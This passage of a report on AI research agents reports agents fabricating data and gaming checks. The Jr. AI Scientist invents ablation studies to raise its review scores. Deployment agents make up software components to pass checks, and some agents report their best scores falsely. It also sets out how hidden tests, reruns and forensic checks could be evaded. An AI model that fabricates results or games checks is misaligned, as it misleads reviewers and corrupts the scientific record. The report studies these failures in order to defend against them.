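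Reasonable feedback can also lead to fabrication. When an automated reviewer asked the Jr. AI Scientist for more thorough ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters), the system often invented them, and its review score rose. For one topic, the developers selected a draft that scored 6 and found more false numbers and claims in the drafts that scored 6.25 and 6.50.

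A paper can often score better without new results. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports that superficial automated edits raised a language-model reviewer's overall score for 36% of papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), rewriting added an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

### Clinical data from a language model

The most direct test of forensic checks on data from a language model is the study of GPT-4o's fictional eye trials by Taloni and Coco, with colleagues. They ran 304 tests on the 12 datasets and found 103 marks of fabrication (33.9%). Their abstract lists 62 of these:

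| Mark of fabrication | Number found |
|---|---|
| Patients' names did not match their gender | 12 |
| First visits took place at weekends | 12 |
| Almost no correlation between variables | 12 |
| Wrongly calculated ages | 9 |
| Repetitive last digits | 7 |
| Suspicious distribution shapes | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

After refinement, only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found a mark, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic.

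More than half of the listed marks involve names, dates or ages, so a checker can find them only in the patients' records, not in a paper that reports means and SDs from the same datasets. Recognising weekend visits as suspicious also requires knowing how eye clinics work, which a checker can't learn by calculation. This knowledge gives the checker an advantage only until the person or program producing the data has it too.

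Some researchers have good reasons to create realistic data. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* evaluates GPT-4o's tables by how closely their statistics resemble those of real surgical patients. The aim is to share useful data without exposing anyone's records. Better tools for this purpose will also make it easier to fabricate convincing data.

### Defences and their costs

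Developers can keep some tests out of training and use them only for a final check. Cundy and Gleave recommend additional monitoring of this kind. Most answers from their deceptive models scored just below the detection threshold used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers. A stricter threshold would have caught more deceptive answers but also raised more false alarms.

Keeping the tests secret is difficult. Statcheck and GRIM are already public, and each rejection reveals something about a hidden test. Developers who use a hidden test to choose among ten versions of an agent are already optimizing against it. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest authors to challenge a mistaken flag.

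A test kept out of training helps most if it uses different evidence from the tests used in training. Of the 56 submissions that evaded Huang, Xu and colleagues' original panel of language models, 44 also passed a second panel that shared no models with the first. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), revising papers with comments from one automated reviewer also raised their acceptance rate with another. The papers may have improved, but the two reviewers may also share preferences. Detectors can become outdated even when nobody trains against them, as TAB-AUDIT did on papers by a newer model.

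Developers could also penalise failed tests without rewarding passes. If every number that passes earns a reward, an agent could pad its papers with numbers that are easy to get right. Penalties alone remove that incentive but make it safer to report fewer numbers. Penalties work better if the agent has to report a fixed set of statistics and a missing one counts as a failure.

The most useful statistics to require are those that constrain each other, such as the size of each group, its mean and SD, the test statistic and the score of every run. Requiring them makes it harder to leave numbers out and exposes carelessly invented ones, but it doesn't help detect results computed from simulated data. It also gives honest authors more chances to make a mistake, so the penalty for a single inconsistency should be small.

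Telling agents not to invent results doesn't work reliably. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to set up software and sometimes replaced missing components with ones they made up in order to pass the checks. An explicit rule against this reduced it but didn't prevent it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small, but the Jr. AI Scientist's developers similarly found that their system tended to ignore instructions not to invent results unless they also gave it detailed, well-organised results to write about.

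Withholding itemised feedback slows trial and error, but it also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. Journals that use statcheck rely on authors to fix the specific results it flags. A reasonable compromise is to give full feedback on public arithmetic tests, which an agent could run anyway, and none on the others.

Requiring authors to deposit their data gives checkers much more to examine. *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* describes a quick script that revealed seven flaws in an earlier dataset from the same ophthalmology group, including no missing values, many patients who were exactly 17 years old, and a measure of eyesight with only five different values. The post also notes that a fictional trial would have no study registry entry and no backup data. These external records are valuable because improving the simulation doesn't create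 them.

Deposits can compromise patients' privacy, and someone has to examine them. They are also often incomplete. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found that 83% of 24 runnable systems had released their code, but the material needed to verify their results was much scarcer. Even complete logs may not reveal an exploit. In Huang, Xu and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw only the final code and score missed 33 of 505 confirmed exploits, and a review of everything the agent had done also missed 12 of those.

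Rerunning a random sample of papers raises the chance of discovering invented results. If a journal reruns 5% of submissions, an agent that submits 20 papers with invented results has a 64% chance of having at least one rerun. The journal should choose the papers after submission, so the agent can't treat them differently.

In *ScientistOne* (2026), rerunning the code reproduced the reported scores in five of 12 papers by one AI system, nine of 12 by another and all 12 by ScientistOne itself. In four of the first system's seven failures, it had reported its best score from a different stage of the project instead of the score of its final code. All four scores could have passed an arithmetic test. The comparison comes from ScientistOne's developers, so the perfect result needs independent confirmation.

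A rerun can also reproduce a faulty evaluation or simulated data. In Huang, Xu and colleagues' study, 38 of the 505 exploits (7.5%) passed an automatic rerun on data that the agent hadn't seen. Clinical trials are too slow and expensive to repeat routinely, so checking a sample of them would mean visiting hospitals to compare the data with patients' records.

Developers can also build reruns into training. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers. A language model that could read the logs and rerun the code judged each attempt against criteria hidden from Faraday. The criteria included how closely the figures matched, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, and scientific integrity.

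In the examples Falck and colleagues examined by hand, Faraday ran the real procedure where other agents had typed in the expected outcome. But they had chosen the cases in which Faraday had the largest lead, and on scientific integrity overall it only matched Claude Opus 4.8. Each training step also required up to 40 hours of judging in total, because the judge assessed each of 80 attempts three times and spent up to ten minutes on each assessment.
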